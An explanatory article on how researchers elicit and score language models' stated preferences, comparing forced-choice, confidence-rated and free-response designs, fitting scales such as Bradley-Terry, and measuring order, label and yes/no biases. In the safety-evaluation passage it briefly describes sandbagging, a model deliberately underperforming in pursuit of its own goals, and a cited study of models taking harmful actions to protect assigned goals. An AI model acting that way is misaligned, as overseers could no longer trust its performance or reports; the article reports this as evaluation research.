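# Eliciting stated preferences from language models: forced-choice, confidence-rated and free-response designs compared

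## What it means to ask a language model for its preferences

Preference elicitation means giving someone choices and working out from their answers what they favour. Pollsters, psychologists and economists have long done this with people, and researchers now do it with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write dilemmas, which are situations with at least two defensible courses of action that serve different values, and present them to a model, usually many times. They then summarise the answers in a preference profile, such as how often the model picks each option or a ranking of values from most to least favoured.

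A small office dilemma is enough to show how this works:

> A colleague has told you a secret, and you promised to keep it. Another colleague will suffer a financial loss unless you tell them what you know.

The options are TELL, which serves honesty, and KEEP, which serves loyalty. If a model picks TELL, it may put honesty above loyalty, but that one answer is not enough to show this. Interpreting the answer requires understanding several other things, starting with how a model produces an answer.

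### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The researcher supplies a text called the prompt, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and the process repeats until the answer ends. The same prompt can therefore produce TELL one time and KEEP the next.

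A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If the model gives TELL an internal score of a and KEEP a score of b, and we ignore all other tokens, then at temperature T

p(TELL) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)).

The choice rate is the share of repeated trials in which a model picks a given option. If a model picks one of two options 70% of the time at temperature 1, the same underlying scores give a choice rate of 84% at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the rate approaches 100%, and the limit is called deterministic decoding. The choice rate can therefore range from 60% to 100% across these settings without any change to the model.

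Studies differ in the sampling temperature they use. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, queried their models at temperature 1. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used temperature 0 and asked each question twenty times, ten with the options in one order and ten in the other. At temperature 0, repeats within an order should nearly all agree, so twenty queries provide little more information than two. Some models also let researchers read token probabilities directly, and reading the probabilities of the two answers once can replace a hundred queries.

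That shortcut fails when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many current models do. The reasoning is itself sampled, so it may focus on the promise in one run and the money in another, and the answer depends on that reasoning. Researchers then have to sample whole responses and count how often each answer appears.

Allowing a model to reason can change the preferences it states. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of a set of statements describing outcomes, from least to most attractive, and checked whether a model ever chose a statement less often over a fixed alternative as the statement became more attractive. For GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, the choice rate never fell in 25.3% of the comparisons with reasoning off and in 58.2% with reasoning on. Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum because they wanted automatic responses. Either choice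 is defensible, but preferences measured under one may be a poor guide to the same model's preferences under the other.

### From a dilemma to a profile

The response format is the form the model's answer may take. Here is the office dilemma in each of the three main formats, with an invented but plausible answer.

| Format | What follows the dilemma in the prompt | A plausible answer |
|---|---|---|
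| Forced choice | Which would you do? A: Tell the other colleague. B: Keep the secret. Answer with A or B only. | A |
| Forced choice with a confidence rating | Which would you do? A: Tell the other colleague. B: Keep the secret. Answer with A or B, then give a number from 0 to 100 for how sure you are of your choice. | A, 65 |
| Free response | What would you do? | I would go back to the colleague who confided in me, explain what the other one stands to lose, and ask to be released from my promise. If that failed, I would probably still give a warning. |

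A bare "A" is easy to count, but it doesn't show how close the choice was. The 65 is a stated confidence, the number the model gives for how sure it is. It is easy to confuse with a choice rate of 65%, but the two may differ. The researcher counts the choice rate over many askings, while the stated confidence is just more text that the model generates. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, separated the two by measuring certainty from how reliably a model picked an action, regardless of the tone of its answers. The free response is the most informative of the three and the hardest to classify. It opens with a course of action that neither option mentions, and someone has to decide whether "probably still give a warning" counts as TELL.

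Whatever the format, the measurement runs through five steps.

1. Write the dilemma. Shi and Scherrer used about 1,400 moral scenarios, which a language model generated and people then filtered, edited and annotated. Half had an obvious right answer, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, which gave the researchers a check on whether a model followed the question at all.
2. Fix the response format. Shi and Scherrer had three: answer with a letter, repeat the chosen action word for word, or say yes or no to preferring one action over the other. With both orders of the actions, that made six templates for every scenario.
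3. Collect the answers. A person asked the same thing twenty times would remember and get annoyed. A model queried afresh each time has no memory of the earlier askings, and this is what makes choice rates practical.
4. Code the answers. Each reply becomes a committed answer, one that clearly favours TELL or KEEP, or else a non-answer, which covers hedges, unreadable output and refusals. Simple matching rules can usually handle single letters. For free responses researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that reads the reply and assigns the code.
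5. Combine the codes into a profile. For one dilemma this can be a choice rate. Over many dilemmas it is more often a ranking of the values at stake.

The steps interact because the choice rate depends on whether non-answers are counted. If twenty askings of the office dilemma give twelve TELLs, six KEEPs and two non-answers, the choice rate for TELL can correctly be reported as 60% of all askings or 67% of those that produced a choice.

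In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 3,000 ready-made dilemmas. In one format, the models chose between two actions. In the other, called expanded choice, they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". The researchers decoded deterministically, used a judge model to sort the replies, and turned the wins and losses into a ranking of 16 values. The results depended heavily on which answers the models were allowed to give.

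### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a model says it favours or would choose, while a revealed preference is what it shows by acting. A model that picks A in the office dilemma has stated a preference for telling, and it reveals that preference if it actually sends the warning when running someone's email.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, trace the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to economics, marketing and the social sciences. Those fields found long ago that people's stated preferences tend towards ideals and socially desirable answers, while their behaviour reflects context and trade-offs.

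Researchers disagree on how to distinguish stated from revealed preferences in language models. Gu and colleagues call a preference "stated" when a model endorses a general principle and "revealed" when it chooses within a detailed scenario, and Mahajan and colleagues use the terms similarly. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object to this usage in *AI Revealed Preferences*, arguing that a model told it controls a runaway trolley could not plausibly take the choice for real. In their experiments, 20 models chose between tasks, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures to Celsius, and then had to carry out the one they picked.

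The stricter usage seems better. It counts every answer to the office dilemma as a stated preference, however vivid the scenario, because no answer makes a real colleague lose money. But it also assumes that doing a task is a consequence for the model in something like the way paying a bill is a consequence for a person, and nobody knows whether it is.

Slama and colleagues tested how well stated preferences predict what a model does. They asked five leading models to choose between 72 entities in pairs, and separately to rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of .91 to .92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The rankings also predicted which entity the models would advise a user to donate to, with correlations of .94 to .98. This is not very surprising, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question.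 A harder test was whether models work better for causes they rank highly. On reading questions where a correct answer would earn a donation for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one leaned the opposite way and two showed no clear pattern. On longer, multi-step tasks that used tools, the researchers found no effect.

### Whether a stable pattern amounts to wanting

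A model that picks TELL 95 times out of 100, in every wording and order, has a stable pattern of answers, but this doesn't show that it wants anyone to be told. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another, so a preference profile in their sense describes a model's answers. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

The best evidence for keeping the two apart comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026). Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition. They told each model that if its piece won, a sponsor would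 fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes high in the model's own ranking and sometimes low. Judge models that could not see this promise preferred the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons, so the tasks left room to try harder and the judges could tell the difference. The models did not simply ignore the sponsor's promise either, because when the promised cause was harmful, quality fell below that of pieces written with no cause attached. Some other incentive might have motivated them, but the experiment shows that a coherent ranking is not enough to infer a motive.

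A language model's choices can depend on something inside it that works like an evaluation of the options. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model whose internal workings anyone can inspect, that predicts which tasks the model will choose. When the researchers pushed the activity for one task along that direction and the activity for its rival the opposite way, the chance that the model chose the first task went from about 1% to about 99% across the range of settings. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. It is less clear whose evaluation this is. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the same measure scored harmful tasks above benign ones. A preference profile may therefore describe the character the model is playing, usually a helpful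 assistant, and need not carry over to another character.

Philosophical questions remain even if a model's behaviour matches its internals. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, note that on demanding views a preference may require consciousness, a particular internal structure, or the right causal links to other mental states. They add that a model's self-reports are evidence of its preferences only if certain conditions hold. The model must have preferences that it can introspect, it must understand the question, and it must be motivated to answer accurately. Repeating the office dilemma many more times would not show that a model meets these conditions.

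### Where the formats come from, and who uses the profiles

All three formats predate language models. Opinion polls have long mixed closed questions, where respondents pick from a list, with open ones. Psychological tests contributed rating scales, such as agreement from 1 to 7, and inventories that make people choose between two statements so that they cannot agree with everything flattering. However, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes the survey methodologist McClendon's warning that forcing a choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

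Asking a language model for its preferences resembles the surveys economists use to value things without a market price, such as a cleaner river. These surveys ask people what they would pay, but nobody collects the money. Wang and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by List and Gallet on the gap between these hypothetical values and actual ones, and suggest that AI systems may show a similar gap.

Anthropic publishes preference results for its own Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September, uses methods similar to all three formats. The company offered Mythos 5.1 pairs of realistic tasks and used the model's choices to rate 3,640 tasks. It also had the model rate its feelings about its own circumstances on a 7-point scale, where 4 is neutral, and the ratings averaged 4.41. Finally, it asked open-ended questions about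 the document that sets out Claude's intended values, and a judge model scored the answers at 8.2 out of 10 for endorsement. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has morally relevant experiences or interests. In 93.9% of its interview responses, the model raised the possibility that it was answering positively only because of its training.

Safety evaluators have a different reason to care about models' preferences. Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, are concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model can hardly sandbag in pursuit of its own goals unless its preferences affect how well it works. The team's mixed results are mildly reassuring, but they cover only preferences between outside entities, in models that did little reasoning before answering.

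AI welfare researchers, who ask whether things could go well or badly for an AI system itself, need the strongest interpretation of the profile to hold. Tagliabue and Dung first asked Claude models what they would like to talk about. They then let the models explore a virtual building where one room contained letters on those favourite topics and the others contained coding problems, repetitive chores and harsh criticism. The models' stated preferences correlated well overall with where they went, though more strongly in some models than in others. Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a wellbeing questionnaire adapted from one for people, but the answers shifted with changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning.

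## From forced choices to a ranking

Each forced choice yields a single letter, and researchers may collect hundreds of thousands of these letters to rank a model's preferences. Turning them into a ranking is mostly arithmetic, but each step adds an assumption that is hard to see in the result.

### From letters to win rates

When researchers put the office dilemma in the letter-only format, they make TELL option A in half the prompts and KEEP option A in the other half, because models can lean towards a letter or a position regardless of content. They ask each version several times and count how often the model chooses each option, whichever letter it has. Suppose the model chooses TELL nine times out of ten when it is option A and five times out of ten when it is option B. TELL's order-balanced choice rate is then 14 out of 20, or 70%. Many papers call this a win rate.

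Someone has to decide which values each option serves before a choice of TELL can count as a win for honesty. Mahajan and colleagues gave a win to every value behind the chosen action and a loss to every value behind the rejected one. If TELL serves honesty and care while KEEP serves loyalty and privacy, one answer changes the record of all four values. This makes good use of scarce answers, but a value can also rise in the ranking because it appears alongside another value that the model favors. If care nearly always appears on the same side as honesty, it is impossible to tell from the wins which of the two the model responded to.

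Other studies count a little differently. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, leaves out any pair in which the chosen and rejected actions serve the same value. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas from Reddit, defines the win rate of one value over another as how often the model sides with the first in dilemmas that contain both. If a value's average win rate is above 0.5, the model usually sides with it over other values.

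Win rates are enough to rank a handful of options. But 500 options make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million queries. Win rates also mislead when options have been compared with different alternatives, since an option wins more often against less preferred ones. Researchers therefore fit a scale that gives each option one number and use it to predict the result for any pair, including pairs they never asked about.

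### Fitting a scale

The most common scale comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each option i a positive strength π_i, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

If u_i is the logarithm of π_i, the same formula reads

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j))),

so only the difference between two options matters. A useful consequence is that odds multiply along a chain. Say honesty beats loyalty 70% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Loyalty beats privacy 80% of the time, which is odds of 4. The model then predicts that honesty beats privacy with odds of 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, or about 90% of the time.

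A researcher who asks about honesty and privacy directly may get a different rate from the one the formula predicts. A result of 80% from twenty independent askings would be unremarkable, since a true rate of 90% produces sixteen wins or fewer about 13% of the time. A rate near 100% over many askings would mean that the order is right but the model chooses more consistently than the formula assumes.

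If the model chooses honesty over privacy 60% of the time over many askings, honesty still ranks first, but no set of strengths can reproduce all three results. With equal numbers of askings per pair, the best-fitting scale predicts 57% for honesty over loyalty, 67% for loyalty over privacy and 73% for honesty over privacy. The observed rates are 70%, 80% and 60%, so each prediction is off by 13 percentage points. The published ranking would still be honesty, loyalty, privacy, with no sign of the misfit. If the rate for honesty over privacy falls below 50%, the preferences form a cycle in which honesty beats loyalty, loyalty beats privacy and privacy beats honesty, so no ranking fits all three. The cause may be the dilemmas rather than the model, since those that set honesty against privacy use different stories from the other two sets and may involve different stakes.

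Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, explain in full how to compute the strengths. They asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. Their algorithm updates each film's strength repeatedly until the strengths settle. For each of the film's opponents, it divides the number of times the two films met by their combined strength. It then adds up these results and divides the film's number of wins by the total to get the new strength. A film that never lost would get an infinite strength, so Jee and Shaw add a small artificial count to the tallies. Once each film has had roughly 15 comparisons, they mostly pair films of similar estimated strength, because comparing a film near the top with one near the bottom provides little information.

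Adding the same amount to every u leaves all the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no absolute zero (*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, 2026), and the model may strongly favour even the lowest-ranked value.

Two other scoring methods are common. In a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the appeal of each option varies from one asking to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the option with the higher draw wins, so that

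P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. If all the variances are equal, this hardly differs from Bradley-Terry: the example gives 91% instead of 90%. The real difference is that each option can have its own variance, so the model can represent an option that is sometimes very attractive and sometimes not. If privacy had seven times the variance of the other two values, the prediction would fall to 87%.

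Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve as Bradley-Terry but update after every contest. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so if a model chooses honesty over loyalty 70% of the time, honesty leads by 147 points, and if it chooses loyalty over privacy 80% of the time, loyalty leads by 241. With a common setting, a favourite expected to win 70% of the time gains 9.6 points for a win and loses 22.4 for a defeat. The final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the contests, because recent ones count most. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a language model doesn't change between the first dilemma and the last, so fitting all the results at once seems better. Mahajan and colleagues used Elo because their dilemmas rarely test one value alone. They then reduced the ratings to ranks from 1 to 16, which discards the distances between values.

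None of these methods accounts for the stakes of each choice. Suppose a model slightly favours honesty over loyalty in nine everyday dilemmas but strongly favours loyalty in a tenth, where someone's life depends on a secret. Honesty ranks higher because it wins nine times out of ten. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that covers this situation. When choices depend on a context that the scoring ignores, and all pairs are equally likely to come up, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their average chance of winning rather than by their expected utility, which would weight each win by how much it mattered.

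### Three ways to read the choice

Researchers read a model's choice between A and B in one of three ways. They can record the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply, without having it generate any text. They can let it generate an answer and pick out the letter, sometimes using software that blocks every other output. Or they can let it write freely and have a classifier assign the text to an option.

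The readings can differ widely. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the likeliest first token with the answer in the full text for six chat models on 414 opinion survey questions. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Part of the mismatch came from refusals, which reached 51.4% in the smallest model, and part from replies that opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure". A model can give C the highest probability among the answer letters, but begin its reply with "Sure" and then choose A.

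First-token readings were also easier to distort. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token reading for the largest Llama 2 gave C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers stayed more consistent than the first-token readings in five of the six models. But written answers are difficult to classify automatically. Simple string matching found the right option in only 55% of test replies, while a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples reached 99%.

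These models date from 2023, and newer ones follow formatting instructions better, so the 66% is probably out of date. But Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, found a similar pattern in ten later open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run). They compared eight ways of producing closed survey answers, using 32 million simulated responses to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Among other things, they tested whether a method gave the same answer when the options switched between letters and full text, or when their order was reversed. The table shows this agreement for five of the methods, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

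| How the researchers obtained the answer | Models of 7–8 billion parameters | Models of 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities after a fixed opening, "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| First-token probabilities, only valid options allowed | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Generated choice, only valid options allowed | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.54 | 0.76 |

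The generated choice also matched human respondents' reported votes better than first-token probabilities did in all three election surveys. That result matters less here because the models were imitating particular voters, not answering for themselves. The agreement figures are more relevant, since an answer that changes with the labels is a poor measure of anyone's preference. They support letting the model generate its answer, but give little reason to prefer free text when the researcher only needs a choice between fixed options. However, blocking every invalid output means that a model that would have refused must pick an option.

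*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for running such comparisons and tests another shortcut, putting all the questions in one prompt. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, asking 16 questions together cut the running time from about three hours and twenty minutes to an hour and a half, and brought the simulated answers of population groups about 8% closer to the human ones. The shortcut is riskier for a preference profile, because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next dilemma and the answers are no longer independent.

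### The claim that models have coherent utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known use of this procedure in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 models. Each prompt showed two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They generally ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and combined the answers from both orders of the outcomes. To avoid asking about every pair, they started with a random selection, fitted a Thurstonian scale, then kept adding pairs whose outcomes looked close on the scale or had few comparisons.

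When the order of the options was swapped, the model sometimes picked the same letter again, and so chose the other outcome. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as a sign of indifference. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which counts as a tie in the fitted scale. In their example, GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it reliably chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They also found that averaging over both orders made the fitted scales better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

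The car example is good evidence that these answers appear when two options are close. It doesn't show that the model is indifferent, because a fixed tendency to choose A could also override a slight preference. The better fit is consistent with both explanations, since averaging cancels a tendency to choose one letter whatever its cause.

Mazeika and colleagues give no rule for replies that are neither A nor B, so a reader cannot tell whether they discarded such a reply, asked the question again or counted the reply as a tie. If a model declined mostly on one subject, its utilities for that subject would rest on the few questions it did answer.

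The researchers concluded from the choices they did collect that large models have coherent utilities, meaning that a single numerical scale explains their preferences well. Cycles became rare, with the largest models producing one in under 1% of sampled triples, compared with a quarter if each choice were a coin flip. In larger models, the fitted scales also predicted choices better, and the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the average utility of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

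The low cycle rate depends partly on which options are compared. A cycle is unlikely when a triple includes outcomes as far apart in value as a kayak and an asteroid strike. Jee and Shaw compared films, often pairing close rivals, and found cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of triples. Their fitted Bradley-Terry models would produce cycles in 16.1% to 19.9% by chance, so the language models' choices were more consistent than the scoring method assumed.

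Some of the utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to how utility grew with the number of lives saved in each country, and calculated from it that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. At this exchange rate, the two options have equal utility, so forced choices between them should be close to even, and the answers are most likely to flip when the order of the options changes. The figure therefore depends partly on treating those flips as indifference.

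### Changing one feature at a time

A scale that fits 500 fixed outcomes may still fail when one of them changes slightly. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with the ladders mentioned in the previous section. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each by varying one feature. In an invented example, a ladder might run from a slow recovery from an illness, with lasting pain, to an immediate and complete one. After checks by people and another model, 100 seven-step ladders remained.

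They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from other categories, asking about each pair 20 times. This took about 420,000 questions per model and produced 3,000 curves, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps over one fixed statement. A curve counts as monotone if it never falls. For example, a curve with rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% is monotone, but if the 65 were 48, it would not be, because it would fall from 50 to 48. They excluded unreadable replies from both the wins and the total.

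| Model | Monotone curves, reasoning off | Monotone curves, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 set-ups, including several models tested in only one mode, was 59.5%. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 family a great deal, helped two other models slightly and made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, whereas *Utility Engineering* would predict that the larger model does better. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models' values are.

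When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Yet they sometimes chose the better step less often than the worse one when each was paired with an outside statement. The direct comparisons make it less likely that flawed ladders explain these reversals, but the checks don't rule it out. In 115 of the original 146 ladders, it was inconclusive whether each step changed only the intended feature, and the team kept such ladders if they passed the other tests.

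Another reply is that the test is too strict, since a single dip fails the whole curve. This would be a serious problem if the answers were random draws, because with twenty askings per step, a perfectly coherent chooser whose true rates rose evenly from 20% to 80% would fail more often than not. But sampling noise explains little at temperature 0, and the dips more likely come from the model reacting to the exact wording of each step. They also tend to be small. The closest monotone curve explained 93% of the variation on average, so the general direction was usually clear.

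The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that rejects all seven steps in favour of a very attractive statement passes without showing any sensitivity to the improvement between steps. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the most monotone curves, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable rise, the lowest share of any set-up. Its score of 80.1% may therefore reflect lopsided comparisons as much as coherent values.

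The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues showed that a model's choices among very different outcomes are mostly consistent. The ladders used by Ajayi and colleagues don't overturn that result, but they show that the order becomes unreliable when differences are small. A ranking of this kind can support the claim that a model puts preventing a disaster above receiving a kayak, but it gives much weaker support to a claim about which of two neighbouring values ranks higher.

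### What a forced choice gains and loses

Forced choice gives every model the same options, and nearly every answer takes the same form, so results are easy to compare across models. It also produces a lot of data cheaply. Ajayi and colleagues paid $4.79 to run their main experiment on GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, and $924 to run it on Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Because each answer adds to a shared scale, a few thousand comparisons can rank hundreds of options.

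Jee and Shaw add that forced choice reduces hedging. Developers train chat models to avoid explicit value judgments, so the models tend to answer open questions about films evasively but state a preference when told to reply with one letter. These preferences were fairly stable across three wordings of the question, which asked which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste. The resulting rankings correlated at about .85. Asking which film the model would recommend to a general audience gave a very different ranking, which correlated with the others at only .26 to .31.

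This argument works only if the hedge hides a preference the model already has, rather than being the accurate answer. Someone who says the office dilemma depends on how large the loss is has not dodged the question, and making them choose a letter creates a preference they did not state. Stable rankings don't distinguish the two cases, because a model may resolve ties the same way every time. Studies that add a neutral option address this more directly.

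A single-letter answer also doesn't show how strong a preference is. Repeating the question helps only to the extent that weaker preferences produce less consistent answers, which they may not. A careful chooser takes either $11 or $1 million over $10 every time, although the difference in value is far larger in the second case. Distances on a Bradley-Terry scale measure how consistently a model chooses, which is only a rough guide to the strength of its preferences.

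Indifference and uncertainty are just as hard to recover. A model that always picks the first option, one that picks at random, and one that has firm views but reads the dilemma differently each time can all have a choice rate of 50%, so the scale puts them at the same point. The third model may be unsure of the facts, such as whether the colleague could recover the money, but quite sure which value should take priority once the facts are known.

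Even a lopsided result doesn't show why a model chose as it did. Jee and Shaw found that critically acclaimed films with little commercial success beat commercial hits with little acclaim in 65.6% to 87.8% of direct contests. They note that the scores cannot show whether a model is drawn to the acclaimed film, put off by the commercial one, or both. In the office dilemma, a model that always picks TELL may favour honesty or may only be avoiding the option that lets a colleague lose money.

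## How option order, labels and wording change forced-choice answers

A model can also favour an option because of how the question presents it, such as the option's letter or position. Researchers try to cancel these two effects by swapping the options. In yes/no questions, a model that nearly always answers "no" will seem to favour loyalty when asked "Should you tell?" and honesty when asked "Should you keep the secret?"

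The size of these effects varies a lot between studies. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, 12 of 15 models chose the first of two options between 45% and 58% of the time, so their bias toward either position appears small.

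But that figure is an average over many questions, and it can be 50% even if order decides each answer, with the model always picking the first option on some questions and always the second on others. Asking each question in both orders reveals the problem. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between texts by people and texts by language models. The share of items that a model decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

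### Position, labels and answer words

Position and label are easy to confuse because the first option nearly always has the label A. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected. D was also the last option, so the system may have favoured either the letter or the position. Shuffling the answer texts can't separate these effects if D stays last, and the position test in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limit. The two effects may have different causes. "A" is more common in English than "D", which could make it a more probable answer whatever it stands for. The last option may be chosen more often because it is the most recent one in the prompt.

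Printing option B above option A would separate the effect of an option's label from the effect of its position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead uses a procedure that cancels both effects. It labels the options in each pair with two random letters and presents the pair in both orders, so that over many pairs no letter or position consistently helps the same option.

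The possible influences on an answer are harder to separate in yes/no questions. Suppose the prompt is "Do you approve of telling the other colleague? Answer yes or no." A model that answers "yes" has chosen TELL, but it has also used a particular word, picked the first answer listed, and affirmed what the question proposed. This last feature is the verdict, and a model may lean towards an affirmative verdict even when it has to answer with a neutral letter. Researchers can also reverse the question's polarity by changing "approve" to "oppose", so that "yes" stands for KEEP.

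### Separating stance from bias

A flip pair is two versions of a question in which some feature favours opposite options. In the simplest case, TELL comes first in one version and second in the other. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses TELL in the first version and p₋ the probability that it chooses TELL in the second. If each TELL scores +1 and each KEEP scores −1, the average scores are 2p₊ − 1 and 2p₋ − 1. The stance is the mean of the two:

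stance = [(2p₊ − 1) + (2p₋ − 1)] / 2 = p₊ + p₋ − 1.

The bias is half the difference between them:

bias = [(2p₊ − 1) − (2p₋ − 1)] / 2 = p₊ − p₋.

In the example from the previous section, the model chose TELL 90% of the time when it came first and 50% when it came second. The stance is 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, and the bias is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the order of the options affects the answer as much as the model's lean towards telling does. The two add up to a score of 0.8 (a 90% choice rate) when TELL comes first, and cancel out to a score of 0 (a 50% choice rate) when it comes second.

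A stance of 0.4 is equivalent to an order-balanced choice rate of 70%, so reporting only that rate leaves out the bias. The bias distinguishes a model that picks at random, which has a bias of 0, from one that always picks the first option, which has a bias of 1. Because the score under each option order must lie between −1 and 1, the sizes of the stance and the bias cannot add up to more than 1, so a model that always chooses TELL has a bias of 0.

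The same arithmetic works for polarity. Let p₊ be the rate of choosing TELL when "yes" means TELL, and p₋ the rate of choosing TELL when "yes" means KEEP. A model that always answers "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1.

### The tendency to answer "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 on dilemmas that included medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing. They found the same bias in a further study with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

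404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model biased toward "no" may answer "no" both to leaving the call and to staying on it. In the everyday dilemmas, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does cite several studies, though, in which the order of scenarios or the wording of a question changed human moral judgments.

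Chatbot training is the most likely source of the bias. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat had a strong bias, while the version without such tuning and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. The comparison is clean but covers only one family of models.

Reversing the whole question changes the meaning of "yes", the first answer and the affirmative verdict at once, so the experiments of Cheung and colleagues can't show which of the three the models reacted to.

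### Crossing the features

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them by varying each feature independently. The experiment used twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues, and ten recent models, most run at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. It ran 1.35 million trials, most of them forced choices, each as a fresh request at temperature 1. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care, so the main results cover the other eighteen.

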